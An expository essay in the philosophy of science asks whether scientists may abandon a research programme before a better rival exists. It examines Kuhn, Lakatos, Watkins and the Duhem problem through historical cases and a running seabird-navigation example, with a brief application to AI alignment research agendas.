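# Whether a research programme may be abandoned before a rival exists

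## What it means to abandon a research programme

Scientists mostly work within frameworks of assumptions, methods and model solutions that a group shares and develops over years. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how these frameworks end. Thomas Kuhn, who popularized the word "paradigm", held that scientists reject one framework only when they accept another. Imre Lakatos held that only a better rival can eliminate a framework.

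Suppose a laboratory has spent ten years trying to show that a certain seabird finds its way across the ocean by smell. The experiments keep failing, and the researchers no longer think smell is the answer. The birds still arrive at the right island each spring, and nobody has a better explanation of how. Should the laboratory stop this research?

The claim that scientists drop a framework only for a better one, or that they should, goes by several names. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, calls it the intertheoretic competition thesis. Other critics call it the No-Interregnum thesis, after the gap between two reigns. "Replacement claim" is a plainer name. To judge the claim, we first need to know what is being dropped and what dropping it involves.

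### Hypothesis, theory, programme, problem

The laboratory could abandon a single hypothesis, a theory or the whole research programme. A hypothesis might be that the birds follow one particular compound that plankton give off. A theory is broader, such as a full account of how odours form a map over the sea and how a bird reads it. The programme includes every theory that the group has tried or might yet try on the assumption that smell guides the bird. The problem of how the birds navigate is separate from any programme and can remain after all of them are abandoned.

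The replacement claim is plainly false of single hypotheses, so the size of what is abandoned matters. Kline gives a case from the study of sunlight. In the 1830s the Scottish scientist David Brewster held that the dark lines in the solar spectrum arise because gases in the sun's atmosphere absorb some of the light. James Forbes, an Edinburgh physicist, reasoned that if this were so, light from the edge of the sun's disc should show more and broader lines than light from the middle, because it passes through more of that atmosphere. He checked during an eclipse in 1836 and found no difference. Brewster repeated the work and agreed that the absorption account had failed and that no satisfactory account existed. No good explanation came until 1859, when the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff gave one. Kline concludes that a sympathetic reader must take Kuhn's claim to cover only theories or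 paradigms.

At the other end of the scale, a field can shelve a problem without judging anything false, and anyone may take it up again later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Kuhn allowed that scientists in a crisis may agree that no solution is in sight, leave the problem to successors with better tools, and return to ordinary work. In Kuhn's account, they shelve the problem but keep the framework. The seabird laboratory faces the reverse, since its framework is failing and its problem is still live.

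### Believing, working and funding

Abandoning a programme can also mean that people stop believing in it, stop working on it or stop paying for it, and any one of these can happen without the others. Suppose the laboratory's director no longer believes the smell hypothesis but continues the funded experiments because they may at least show where it fails. A colleague still believes it, and the grant would still cover her work, but she has stopped until someone builds a sensor fine enough to detect the odours at sea. Then the foundation that pays for everything changes its priorities and ends the grant. A retired member of the group, as convinced as ever, continues at home with the old recordings.

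Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the present debate to the American philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true. To pursue it is to spend effort improving it or using it in other research. A theory can merit one without the other. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was well worth pursuing, but few had grounds to accept it because most research at the time favoured excess acid as the cause. Conversely, the mathematician David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants solved a long-standing problem so well that it marked the end of a line of research.

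A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Scientific Method*, adds a further stance, use. Engineers build bridges with classical physics although physicists no longer accept it as the best description of the world. According to the same chapter, a community can reject only what it once accepted. Chemists accepted and later rejected phlogiston, the substance they had thought escaped from burning things. Physicists have never accepted M-theory, a version of string theory, so they cannot reject it and can only stop working on it. The smell programme is in the same position. If the replacement claim is about rejection in this strict sense, it may not apply to the laboratory, and applying it there would require a separate argument about effort.

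Funders decide which projects to support, usually from a longer list of options than the researchers have. Philosophers call a project pursuitworthy if it merits further effort, and Fischer distinguishes a comparative sense, in which one project merits effort more than another, from an absolute sense, in which a project merits effort at all. A foundation can compare the smell programme with cancer research, so it can find a better use for its money even if there is no rival theory of bird navigation. Fischer also reports a distinction between what is worth pursuing for a research community and what is worth pursuing for one scientist with particular training and equipment. A field may therefore have good reason to continue some work on smell while this team has good reason to leave it.

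### Programmes and rivals

Kuhn called the framework a paradigm, meaning the achievements and assumptions that guide a field's ordinary research. He used the word so loosely that he later proposed a replacement, "disciplinary matrix". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this matrix into basic laws, beliefs about what exists, values for judging research, and model solutions to problems. An anomaly is an observation that a theory should account for but does not. Every framework has anomalies, and scientists leave many of them alone for years.

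For Lakatos, a research programme is a series of theories that share a core of assumptions and a plan for developing them. Lakatos (1973) illustrated this with Newton's programme in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*. Its hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, which its defenders do not give up. They do alter the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, such as those about how the atmosphere bends light. When a planet strays from its predicted path, the Newtonian checks the belt first, and may even posit an unseen planet to save the core.

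Lakatos called a research programme progressive while its theories lead to new facts. He did not judge programmes by counting their anomalies, because every programme has them. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used its theory to predict correctly when a comet would return. A programme is degenerating when its defenders only patch it after the fact and it no longer makes new predictions that observation confirms. Lakatos's example was Marxism. By his account, its defenders came up with a theory of imperialism to explain why workers had grown richer when Marxism had predicted they would grow poorer.

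Under Lakatos's definition, someone has left a research programme when they have given up its hard core, which is a fairly sharp test. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, treats leaving a programme and giving up its core as the same act. Laudan, by contrast, held that any part of a research tradition can be revised, and he pointed to Aristotelians who dropped the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible and remained Aristotelians. If the laboratory decides that its birds steer partly by smell and partly by the stars, Laudan could call that a revision, while a follower of Lakatos would first ask whether "smell alone" had been part of the core. Lakatos's test is more useful here because without some fixed core it is hard to say that anyone has abandoned a programme.

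Branahl proposes a further category, the stagnant programme, in which evidence has stopped coming for reasons outside the researchers' control. He draws much of his support from fundamental physics, and he does not count stagnation against a programme. The colleague who is waiting for her sensor would call smell research stagnant, while the director would call it degenerating. Researchers could easily use the category as an excuse to continue, and Paul Feyerabend, a critic and friend of Lakatos, had already mocked the patience in Lakatos's scheme by asking "why not wait a bit longer?" Branahl tries to block the excuse with explicit criteria, the main one being that the obstacle must lie in the means of getting data. The laboratory would have trouble meeting that criterion, because its experiments ran and went wrong.

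A rival is another framework that addresses the same problem and can be compared with the first. A worked-out account of how the birds sense the earth's magnetic field would be a rival to smell, but a feeling that it must be something else would not. Some cases fall in between. Fischer takes up Eli Lichtenstein's argument that Copernicus, when he began to promote a sun-centred astronomy, had no complete framework to set against the old one, only a judgement that further repairs to the earth-centred systems would not make them both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper change might do better.

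### The Duhem problem

Why not simply drop a programme when its predictions fail? The standard difficulty comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A theory on its own has no consequences that anyone can observe. A prediction follows only from the theory together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

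If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
Not O.
Therefore T, or at least one of A₁ to Aₙ, is false.

A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption behind it was false, but logic alone does not identify which. Suppose a laboratory testing whether birds navigate by smell blocks their nostrils, predicts that they will get lost, and finds them all back at the nest. Smell may not guide them, but the plugs may also have leaked, or the birds may have been able to see the coast from the release point. Duhem compared the physicist with a doctor, who has to infer where an illness lies from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

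Duhem's main case was the theory that light consists of fast particles. It implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment showed the reverse. Duhem argued that the result refuted the assumptions Newton and his followers had used only when taken together. He thought physicists could have built a new particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

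The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which a planet departed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. When Uranus did so, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so they posited another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet exists. Newton's theory still remained accepted for some sixty years after the Mercury anomaly was discovered in 1859, until general relativity replaced it around 1920, according to eCampusOntario's *The Laws of Scientific Change*. Astronomers could not have told from the two failed predictions alone that an auxiliary assumption was at fault in one case and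 the theory in the other.

Forbes's eclipse observation shows the risk of giving up a hypothesis quickly. He and Brewster dropped the idea that absorption in the sun's atmosphere causes the dark lines in the solar spectrum, but Kirchhoff's later explanation also attributed the lines to such absorption. The hypothesis they dropped was close to the truth, and Forbes's mistake was in his assumption about light from the edge of the sun's disc.

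Still, the argument rules out only proof that a theory is false, and people stop believing things on much less than proof. The laboratory can test its plugs and move its release point inland, and each check that finds no fault in the experiment makes the smell theory harder to defend.

### Description and advice

The replacement claim can be a description, that scientists do not drop a framework until they have accepted a better one, or advice, that they should not. The same writers make both claims, often a few lines apart. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it and laid down a rule: "There must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory." As historical support, he wrote that the planets' elliptical paths may have refuted Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets round,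 but that only Newton's theory made anyone reject it.

Historical evidence of that kind cannot justify the rule alone. Even if historians examined every framework on record and found none that ended without a successor, the rule might still be bad advice, since scientists can have poor reasons for staying with a framework. Their training, equipment and reputations are all tied to it, and what helps their careers may not advance knowledge. Fischer cites the incentive to publish many results quickly instead of checking whether they hold up.

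If the claim that scientists keep a framework until they have a replacement is meant to hold without exception, one clear case of a field giving up its framework with nothing to replace it would refute the claim. The advice to wait for a replacement could survive, because a defender could say that the field had made a mistake. Nor would a sound argument for the advice show that anyone follows it. In the late eighteenth century, as eCampusOntario points out, the official rule was to generalise from experiments and never postulate unobservable things, but the accepted theories of the day relied on an unobservable electric fluid and on absolute space.

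The historical record bears on advice about when to abandon a programme once it includes outcomes. If fields that stopped early regularly missed discoveries that more stubborn fields went on to make, that is a reason for patience, but it has to be weighed against the years people spent on programmes that never recovered. Defining "reject" as "replace" makes the claim that programmes are rejected only when they are replaced true but empty, and Kline rightly objects to settling the question that way.

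### Alignment agendas

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research towards that end, with its own assumptions about what makes the problem hard and what kind of method could solve it. Researchers have dropped some of these agendas before finding a replacement, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did with one of its own.

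Such agendas have more in common with the seabird laboratory than with Newtonian physics. Their supporters thought them worth pursuing, but the field never accepted any of them as the solution, so giving one up is mainly a decision about effort and money. The stakes are higher than they were for the laboratory, though. Ornithologists can go thirty years without studying how a bird navigates and the birds will be no worse off, but companies go on building more capable AI systems whether or not anyone is working on a given agenda.

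## Kuhn, 1962: a paradigm is rejected only when another is accepted

In chapter VIII of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists declare a theory invalid only if another candidate is available to take its place. The chapter deals with crisis, the state of a field whose members have lost confidence that their paradigm can solve some stubborn problem. Kuhn wrote that scientists in a crisis may begin to consider alternatives, but they do not renounce the paradigm that led them there.

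A few lines later Kuhn went further: "The decision to reject one paradigm is always simultaneously the decision to accept another." Under his milder wording, a field with a promising candidate could give up the old framework and then spend ten years deciding whether to accept the new one, which the stronger wording rules out. Kline used the stronger wording to define the thesis he attacked.

Kuhn supported the claim with the historical record, an argument about misfits between theory and observation, and a point about what research is.

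### The historical record

Kuhn presented the claim partly as a report of historical fact. When scientists reject a paradigm, he wrote, they compare it with both nature and another paradigm. He said historians had found nothing like the textbook picture, in which scientists compare a theory only with nature and reject it if the two disagree.

Kuhn's main examples of rejected frameworks include earth-centred astronomy and the phlogiston theory, and in each case a successor took over. But he chose them as examples of revolutions, which he defined as episodes in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one in whole or in part. Examples chosen this way cannot include a framework that ended without a successor. A fairer test would start from crises and trace how each one ended.

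Kuhn also pointed to anomalies that scientists knew about and tolerated for decades. For instance, Newton's theory gave the wrong speed for sound, but physicists kept the theory. Experiments on heat, which they did for a different purpose, eventually removed the discrepancy. Such cases are good evidence that an anomaly alone is not enough to make scientists give up a theory, but not that only a rival can, since a long run of failed repairs might do it too.

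### Misfits everywhere

In chapter XII of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued against Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by refuting theories. No theory ever solves all its puzzles, and its solutions are often imperfect. If every mismatch between a theory and the data were a ground for rejection, scientists ought to reject all theories at all times. If only severe mismatches count, Popper's followers need a way to measure severity, a "degree of falsification". Kuhn expected them to face the same difficulties in developing one as philosophers who had tried to say how probable a theory is.

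Kuhn argued that nobody can work out a theory's probability by comparing it with every other theory that might fit the same data, or by imagining every test it might have to pass. He thought people cannot survey all the possibilities because they think up theories and tests from within one paradigm or another and have no neutral language for describing what they observe.

In Chapter VIII, Kuhn also argued that scientists disagree about which misfits between theory and observation are serious. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier saw evidence against the phlogiston theory where his English contemporary Joseph Priestley saw a puzzle the theory had solved. Even a crisis does not turn a puzzle into a refutation, Kuhn wrote, because "there is no such sharp dividing line." He thought very few frameworks had ever seemed free of misfits. Those few, such as geometric optics, had soon stopped producing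 research problems and become tools for engineers.

A rival gives scientists something to compare a theory with. Kuhn thought that we can't say precisely whether a single theory fits the facts, but that it makes good sense to ask which of two theories fits them better. Neither Priestley's theory nor Lavoisier's agreed exactly with the observations, yet few chemists took more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's fitted better.

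This is the most persuasive part of Kuhn's case, but it proves less than he needed. He wrote that an anomaly becomes pressing if it calls a basic assumption of the paradigm into question, blocks a practical use such as reforming the calendar, or has simply lasted too long. He doubted that any general rule lay behind these judgements, but he was sure that scientists make them. If scientists can tell that a theory is in deep trouble without a sharp line, it is hard to see why they need one to conclude that it is false. Kline adds that rejecting a theory does not require conclusive proof against it.

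The comparison with a rival is also less straightforward than the dilemma requires. Kuhn went on to say that supporters of competing paradigms disagree about which problems a paradigm has to solve. He thought science would have had very few major revolutions if hard-headed people had judged each new candidate from the start by its ability to solve problems.

### "Still remain scientists"

Kuhn's third argument is that once a field has found its first paradigm, "there is no such thing as research in the absence of any paradigm." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that the paradigm supplies the puzzles, suggests how to attack them and sets the standard for a good solution. Someone who drops it without replacing it has no way to continue doing research. Kuhn wrote that to abandon a paradigm this way "is to reject science itself."

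Kuhn predicted that his generalisation that scientists do not reject paradigms because of anomalies would become something like a definition for the people who accepted it: "They could not do so and still remain scientists." He observed that a scientific law can start as a hard-won finding and change in this way. Newton's second law of motion took centuries of research, but a committed Newtonian treats it almost as a truth of logic. Before John Dalton's work on atoms, the rule that elements combine in fixed proportions was an occasional and doubtful experimental result. Afterwards it was part of what chemists meant by "compound", and no experiment alone could have upset it.

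Within two pages, Kuhn turned a report of what scientists have done into a condition for being a scientist. He wrote that some people have undoubtedly left science because they could not bear a crisis, though history is unlikely to record their names. He regarded leaving science as the only kind of paradigm rejection that anomalies can cause by themselves. In his view, it reflects on the person, not the paradigm, and colleagues will see that person as a carpenter who blames his tools. He gave no example of such a person and did not consider that one of them might have been right about the paradigm.

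Under this rule, no individual case can count against the claim. If a historian found a chemist who gave up phlogiston before anyone had thought of oxygen, a defender could answer that the chemist had stopped being a scientist, and could say the same of a whole field. The claim can be tested only if we decide on other grounds who counts as a scientist, for instance by whether people still run experiments, publish results and train students. A group that declared its framework false, adopted no other and went on measuring things would then be a counterexample.

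Kuhn noted that he had given signs of a breakdown in ordinary research that apply whether or not a revolution follows, so a crisis is not defined merely as whatever precedes a revolution. But in chapter VIII he gave no comparable signs of being a scientist.

Kuhn's own descriptions of crisis also complicate the claim. Einstein recalled feeling as if the ground had been pulled from under him, with no firm foundation in sight. According to Kuhn, Einstein could already see how several anomalies were related before he had a substitute for classical mechanics. More generally, a scientist facing a deep anomaly knows that the rules of his field cannot be quite right, and pushes them harder than ever to find out where they fail. Such scientists stop believing their paradigm, or at least not all of it survives their doubt, before they have another, but they keep using it. The replacement claim therefore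 holds for them only if rejecting a paradigm means ceasing to work with it, rather than ceasing to believe it.

### The moon's perigee

Kuhn's main example of scientists' patience with an anomaly is the motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. The orbit is roughly an ellipse that slowly turns, and Newton's theory of gravitation should predict the rate. Kuhn wrote that for sixty years after Newton first calculated it, the predicted rate remained only half the observed rate.

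In the 1740s three of the best mathematicians in Europe, Leonhard Euler, Jean le Rond d'Alembert and Alexis Clairaut, all ran into the discrepancy. *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), a French history of celestial mechanics, reports that under the theory the line should advance 1°31′28″ with each revolution of the moon, and so take about 236 revolutions, or some 18 years, to come full circle. The real line takes about half as long.

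The calculation was hard because both the earth and the sun pull on the moon. By 1740 mathematicians could write this three-body problem as four differential equations, according to Physics Today's *The 18th century battle over lunar motion*, but they could solve the equations only approximately, so they had to choose which small terms to leave out. Clairaut left out too much in his first lunar theory of 1747, according to *Historical note*, a University of Texas web page. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, wrote that an approximation mathematicians had trusted as nearly exact turned out "to give only half the truth."

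Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Kuhn wrote that people occasionally proposed modifying the law during those sixty years, but that "no one took these proposals very seriously". But Whewell's *History of the Inductive Sciences*, which Kuhn cited for the episode, reports that the discrepancy caused so much disquiet that Clairaut himself suggested changing the law. Clairaut did not find that Newton had been right until he was working out the consequences of his own suggestion.

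Kuhn dated the solution to 1750, which is slightly late. According to Merz (1906), a historian of European thought, Clairaut told the Academy of Sciences in May 1749 that he had reconciled the motion of the moon's apogee with the inverse-square law by including effects he had earlier neglected. Some doubts remained. In *Of the mean motion of the moon's apogee*, a letter of April 1750, Murdocke noted that Clairaut's hypothesis "is given up", but complained that people still regarded Newton's propositions on the subject as mathematical fictions.

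Keeping Newton's law in 1747 proved right, since anyone who dropped it then would have done so because of a faulty calculation. But Clairaut also gave an alternative a serious trial, which led him to discover his mistake. The episode therefore supports exploring a modified theory while keeping the original in use more than it supports leaving the original alone. It provides little evidence on dropping a framework with nothing to replace it, because Clairaut had a modified law to offer.

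Kuhn also chose the example knowing how it ended. Mercury's orbit, which he mentions in the same paragraph, puzzled astronomers for about as long, and only a new theory of gravitation explained it. Nobody in 1747 could have told from the size of the moon's discrepancy whether Newton's law or the mathematics was at fault.

### How a crisis ends

According to Kuhn, every crisis ends in one of three ways:

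- **Solution.** Ordinary research finally handles the problem, although some people had taken it for the end of the paradigm.
- **Shelving.** The problem resists even radical new approaches, and scientists set it aside for a later generation.
- **Succession.** A new candidate for paradigm appears, and a battle over its acceptance follows.

Of the ways Kuhn said a crisis could end, only succession replaces the paradigm, and he said this ending concerned him most. A crisis can also end in shelving, when scientists set the problem aside for later work. Kuhn gave shelving three sentences and no example. Physicists had set aside discrepancies in the speed of sound and the motion of Mercury, but by his account neither had caused a crisis, so neither is an example of a crisis that ended in shelving.

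Shelving a problem is strictly consistent with the replacement claim, because the paradigm stays in place, but Kuhn's account of how a crisis deepens makes the two harder to reconcile. As the problem persists, more of the field's leading members turn to it, and many come to regard it as the subject matter of their discipline. They propose so many partial repairs that few still agree on what the paradigm is, and they begin to question even standard solutions to old problems. If they then shelve the problem, they return to a framework they have doubted for years, having learned nothing that should restore their trust in it. If most of the field's work had come to centre on that problem, shelving it is hardly different from shelving the paradigm.

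Kuhn also allowed scientists to shelve an anomaly, even if that left nobody working on the place where the theory fails. He wrote that they are often willing to wait, particularly when the field offers many other problems. So scientists could doubt their framework before they had another, and stop working on its worst problem without solving it. But Kuhn did not think a group could go on doing research with no framework at all.

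Even there Kuhn was not entirely firm. In chapter IX he compared scientific revolutions with political ones, in which people partly give up one set of institutions for another. "In the interim," he wrote, "society is not fully governed by institutions at all." He added that crisis weakens the hold of paradigms in the same way.

### Watkins's five theses

Kuhn faced his critics at Bedford College, London, on 13 July 1965, in a session that Popper chaired. John Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and an ally of Popper's, replied to him. Feyerabend and Lakatos had been due to speak, but Feyerabend could not come and Lakatos was too busy running the colloquium, so Watkins took over at a few weeks' notice. He recalled in *Against 'Normal Science'* that he read Kuhn's paper in instalments as they arrived from across the Atlantic. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) printed the exchange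 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

Watkins's target was normal science, Kuhn's term for everyday research within a paradigm. To Watkins it looked like a closed society of closed minds, and he doubted that a new paradigm could ever come out of it. He found five theses in Kuhn's work:

- **Paradigm-Monopoly.** A scientist under the sway of one paradigm cannot seriously entertain a rival.
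- **No-Interregnum.** Little or no time passes between the end of the old paradigm's reign over a scientist's mind and the start of the new one's.
- **Incompatibility.** The new paradigm contradicts the old.
- **Gestalt-Switch.** A scientist changes paradigms quickly and all at once, as a viewer does when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit.
- **Instant-Paradigm.** The inventor of a new paradigm thinks of it all at once.

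Watkins derived the last two theses from the first three. The Gestalt-Switch thesis, that a scientist must change paradigms in a single step rather than gradually, follows because he can hold only one paradigm at a time, he is never without one, and the new paradigm contradicts the old one.

If a paradigm is rejected only when another is accepted, the first person to adopt a new paradigm must invent it and convert to it at the same time. Later converts can adopt a paradigm that already exists, but nobody has thought of it before him, and he cannot have been working on it himself because he was thinking entirely within the old one. If his conversion is sudden, so is his invention, which must also be substantial enough from the start to turn him against a well-developed theory. Kuhn accepted this conclusion, writing that the new paradigm, or a sufficient hint of it, emerges all at once, "sometimes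 in the middle of the night".

Watkins thought that even a genius could not create a new paradigm in one night. His counterexample was the inverse-square law, an important part of Newton's theory. Duhem had traced its evolution back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle's idea that bodies seek the centre of the earth. If the Instant-Paradigm thesis is false, at least one of its three premises must be false too. Watkins kept Incompatibility, because Popper also wanted new theories to contradict old ones. He concluded that Paradigm-Monopoly "and/or" No-Interregnum must be rejected, and said that the two are connected. He argued that a new paradigm takes years to develop, so scientists must have been thinking heretical thoughts long before they adopted it.

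The Paradigm-Monopoly and No-Interregnum theses are less closely connected than Watkins supposed. An astronomer could calculate with the old theory by day and spend ten years of evenings building a rival. Paradigm-Monopoly would be false of him because he has two frameworks in mind, but No-Interregnum would be true because he is never without one. He would not need to invent the rival overnight, so giving up Paradigm-Monopoly is enough to avoid the Instant-Paradigm thesis. The slow growth of the inverse-square law is also evidence that frameworks overlap, with no interregnum between them. Watkins's argument therefore did not refute the No-Interregnum thesis, which he named.

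Watkins's second historical objection was to the view that revolutions need crises. Kepler's laws dominated the study of planetary motion before Newton, and the only puzzle Watkins could find was a disturbance in Saturn's orbit whenever the planet passed Jupiter. He concluded that a new theory can displace an old one that is in no serious difficulty. Even if he was right, the example does not count against Kuhn's claim about replacement, because Newton's theory was available to replace Kepler's laws.

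### Kuhn's reply

Kuhn finished "Reflections on my Critics", his reply to the whole volume, in 1969. He answered Watkins on several points but did not take up the No-Interregnum thesis by name. On Kepler, Kuhn suggested that Newton's corrections to the planets' orbits may not have been a revolution for astronomers. He said the revolution was in mechanics, which had been in crisis since scientists accepted Copernicus's system.

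Kuhn came closest to the No-Interregnum thesis in his defence of normal science. He argued that scientists need frameworks and that "to break with one is inevitably to break into another". He claimed that Popper agreed, and had earlier quoted Popper's 1948 remark that freeing oneself from a tradition is really only changing to another. He said his critics could not hold both that frameworks are essential and that scientists can step out of them at will.

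That is a fair reply to Popper but a weak defence of the replacement claim. The framework someone moves into need not be better than the old one or address the same problem. A chemist who gives up on explaining combustion and starts studying crystals has moved into another framework, but chemistry still has no new account of combustion.

Kuhn also withdrew, in a footnote, his earlier claim that a field goes through a period before its first paradigm. He now held that every scientific community has paradigms, including the competing schools of a young science. If so, no community can be without a paradigm, by definition, which makes his 1962 claim harder to refute but less informative.

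Watkins had complained that Kuhn could not say how much anomaly is too much. Kuhn agreed that his account was vague on this point but thought the vagueness useful, because scientists should spread the risk of error by differing in how much anomaly they will tolerate. Most judgements that a theory has broken down prove to be wrong. If everyone made such a judgement together, nobody would be left to show how the theory could deal with the anomaly, as it usually does. But some scientists must take the risk of making one, or nobody would look for an alternative.

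On this account, some scientists should lose confidence in a theory before a replacement exists, because they are the ones who will look for one. The claim that a paradigm is rejected only when another is accepted then applies to the group, not to each of its members.

The same reply includes Kuhn's history of a crisis that looks very like an interregnum. From 1922 physicists became increasingly sure that existing techniques could not solve three problems in early quantum theory, including the structure of the helium atom. They tried wilder and wilder versions of the theory, and Wolfgang Pauli wished he had never heard of physics. Matrix mechanics, the first form of modern quantum mechanics, ended the crisis barely three years after it began. Kuhn could say that physicists had not rejected the old theory in the meantime, because they were still working with it, but they had certainly stopped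 expecting it to succeed as it stood.

The episode supports the advice to keep working more than it supports the claim that scientists reject a paradigm only when they accept another. According to Kuhn, two of the three problems proved immensely informative, and work on them led step by step to matrix mechanics. Physicists who had given up in 1922 would not have found it by that route.

Feyerabend had asked whether Kuhn was describing what scientists do or telling them what to do, and Kuhn answered that he was doing both. He argued that the way scientists behave serves essential functions, so they should continue unless some other behaviour would serve those functions as well. The argument depends on its claim about functions. Keeping a doubtful paradigm in use is worthwhile only as long as scientists learn from its failures, as they did in the 1920s. Its usefulness in this respect gives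 them no reason to believe it.

Kuhn also restricted the advice to mature sciences. He wrote that a field becomes mature when it has a theory that makes concrete predictions and consistently gets some of them right. The theory must explain why the field's methods work and how to improve them, and the improvements must be hard enough to challenge very able people. Chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century did not qualify, nor did many social sciences in Kuhn's day. He thought Popper's strategy of constant criticism was the best available for such fields, so their members cannot cite Kuhn to justify keeping a framework until a better one arrives.

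## Lakatos, 1970: a programme is eliminated only by a better rival

Kuhn defended the replacement claim by pointing to how scientists behave and to what a group needs to do research at all. Lakatos reached much the same conclusion by a different argument in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", an essay in the volume he edited with Musgrave. He thought Kuhn had reduced scientific change to "mob psychology", and he wanted to show that waiting for a better rival is rational.

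### When one theory falsifies another

Lakatos argued against what he called naive falsificationism, the view that an experiment alone can refute a theory. He argued that this standard makes scientists look foolish. By that standard, they were far too slow to give up Newton's theory of gravitation, and Galileo's followers were far too rash in accepting a moving earth despite plenty of evidence against it. He held that a test usually involves at least two rival theories as well as the experiment.

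He therefore proposed a new definition. A theory T counts as falsified if and only if someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts more than T does, including facts that T makes improbable or rules out.
2. T′ explains the earlier success of T. Whatever tests have not refuted in T also follows from T′, within the limits of observational error.
3. Observation has confirmed some of the additional predictions.

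Let T be the theory that seabirds find their island by smell, and T′ the theory that they follow the earth's magnetic field. T′ might predict that a bird with a small magnet on its head will get lost, which we would not expect if birds navigated by smell. To replace T, T′ would also have to explain whatever T got right, such as that birds set off more accurately when the wind blows from the island. An experiment would then have to show that birds fitted with magnets do get lost.

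Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". This follows from the definition, because all three conditions require a T′. Until someone proposes one, T remains unfalsified however many of its predictions have failed. The third condition also requires a confirmed prediction, so a rival that is only promising on paper does not falsify T. Lakatos noted that confirmation might take an indefinite time.

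Popper had remarked that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they falsify one. Lakatos replied that they must have one, because he thought that without it a refutation shows only that we have been too unimaginative to find a way to rescue the theory.

Feyerabend doubted that new theories meet the second condition. He and Kuhn had agreed in conversation that a new theory, though often better, could not always answer every question its predecessor had. He also argued that some pairs of theories have no consequences in common. In special relativity the length of an object depends on its velocity relative to a frame of reference, but in classical mechanics it does not, so "length" means different things in the two theories. If Feyerabend was right, very few theories have been falsified in Lakatos's sense, even among those that physicists replaced long ago. Lakatos answered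 briefly that a dictionary can make such theories comparable. That seems good enough for working physicists, who get nearly the same numbers from both theories at low speeds, but Feyerabend denied that equal numbers make the concepts the same.

### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the sun, slowly moves round, as the moon's perigee does. It moves about 43 seconds of arc (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory implies, even when the theory accounts for the pull of the other planets.

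Lakatos worked out what a consistent naive falsificationist would have to do about this. The prediction depends on Newton's theory, on measurements of the planets and on the assumption that nothing else is disturbing Mercury. The falsificationist first checks the measurements. He then tests the assumption by naming possible disturbances and looking for them, as astronomers did when they searched for the planet Vulcan. Once enough searches have failed, he accepts that nothing else is disturbing Mercury, so the error must be in Newton's theory. He must then declare the theory refuted and regard further work on it as irrational.

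Physicists knew for decades that Mercury's orbit was an anomaly for Newton's theory, but they accepted it as a refutation only when Einstein's theory explained it better. Lakatos wrote that it took them eighty-five years to go from accepting the orbit as an anomaly to accepting it as a refutation. His figure looks too high, since the interval was nearer sixty years.

Mercury's orbit was the same as before, but Einstein's theory now provided a rival to Newton's, T′. It explained what Newton's had explained, accounted for Mercury's orbit, and implied that light bends near a large mass, which observers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. Lakatos accordingly redefined "counterevidence" so that an observation counts against an old theory only if it also confirms a new one that explains the old one's success.

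Lakatos was less clear about which observation completed the refutation. He said that "prediction" included explaining facts already known, so Mercury's orbit could count as one of the confirmed extra predictions. Two pages later he described a novel fact as one that nobody had expected, but astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit. On that stricter reading, Newton's theory was not falsified until the eclipse, even though Einstein had explained the orbit in 1915.

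Physicists lost little by keeping Newton's theory despite its error about Mercury's orbit, because it still predicted almost everything else in the solar system. The seabird laboratory has no such record of success, so the Mercury case is a poor guide to whether it should keep its own programme.

### Is the rule more than a definition?

In a footnote added while the essay was in press, Lakatos suggested that it might be better to drop the words "refutation" and "falsification", and to call failed predictions "anomalies" and falsified theories "superseded". In these terms, his rule is that nothing supersedes a theory until a better one emerges. Nobody would disagree with that, but it leaves open whether scientists may give up a theory that nothing has superseded.

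Lakatos tied elimination to a better rival because of Duhem's problem. Naive falsificationists have to decide at once which assumption to blame, and they may decide wrongly. Lakatos proposed that scientists postpone the decision, suspect every part of the system, try to replace each, and give up whichever part turns out to have a better replacement. He called this "a slower but possibly safer process".

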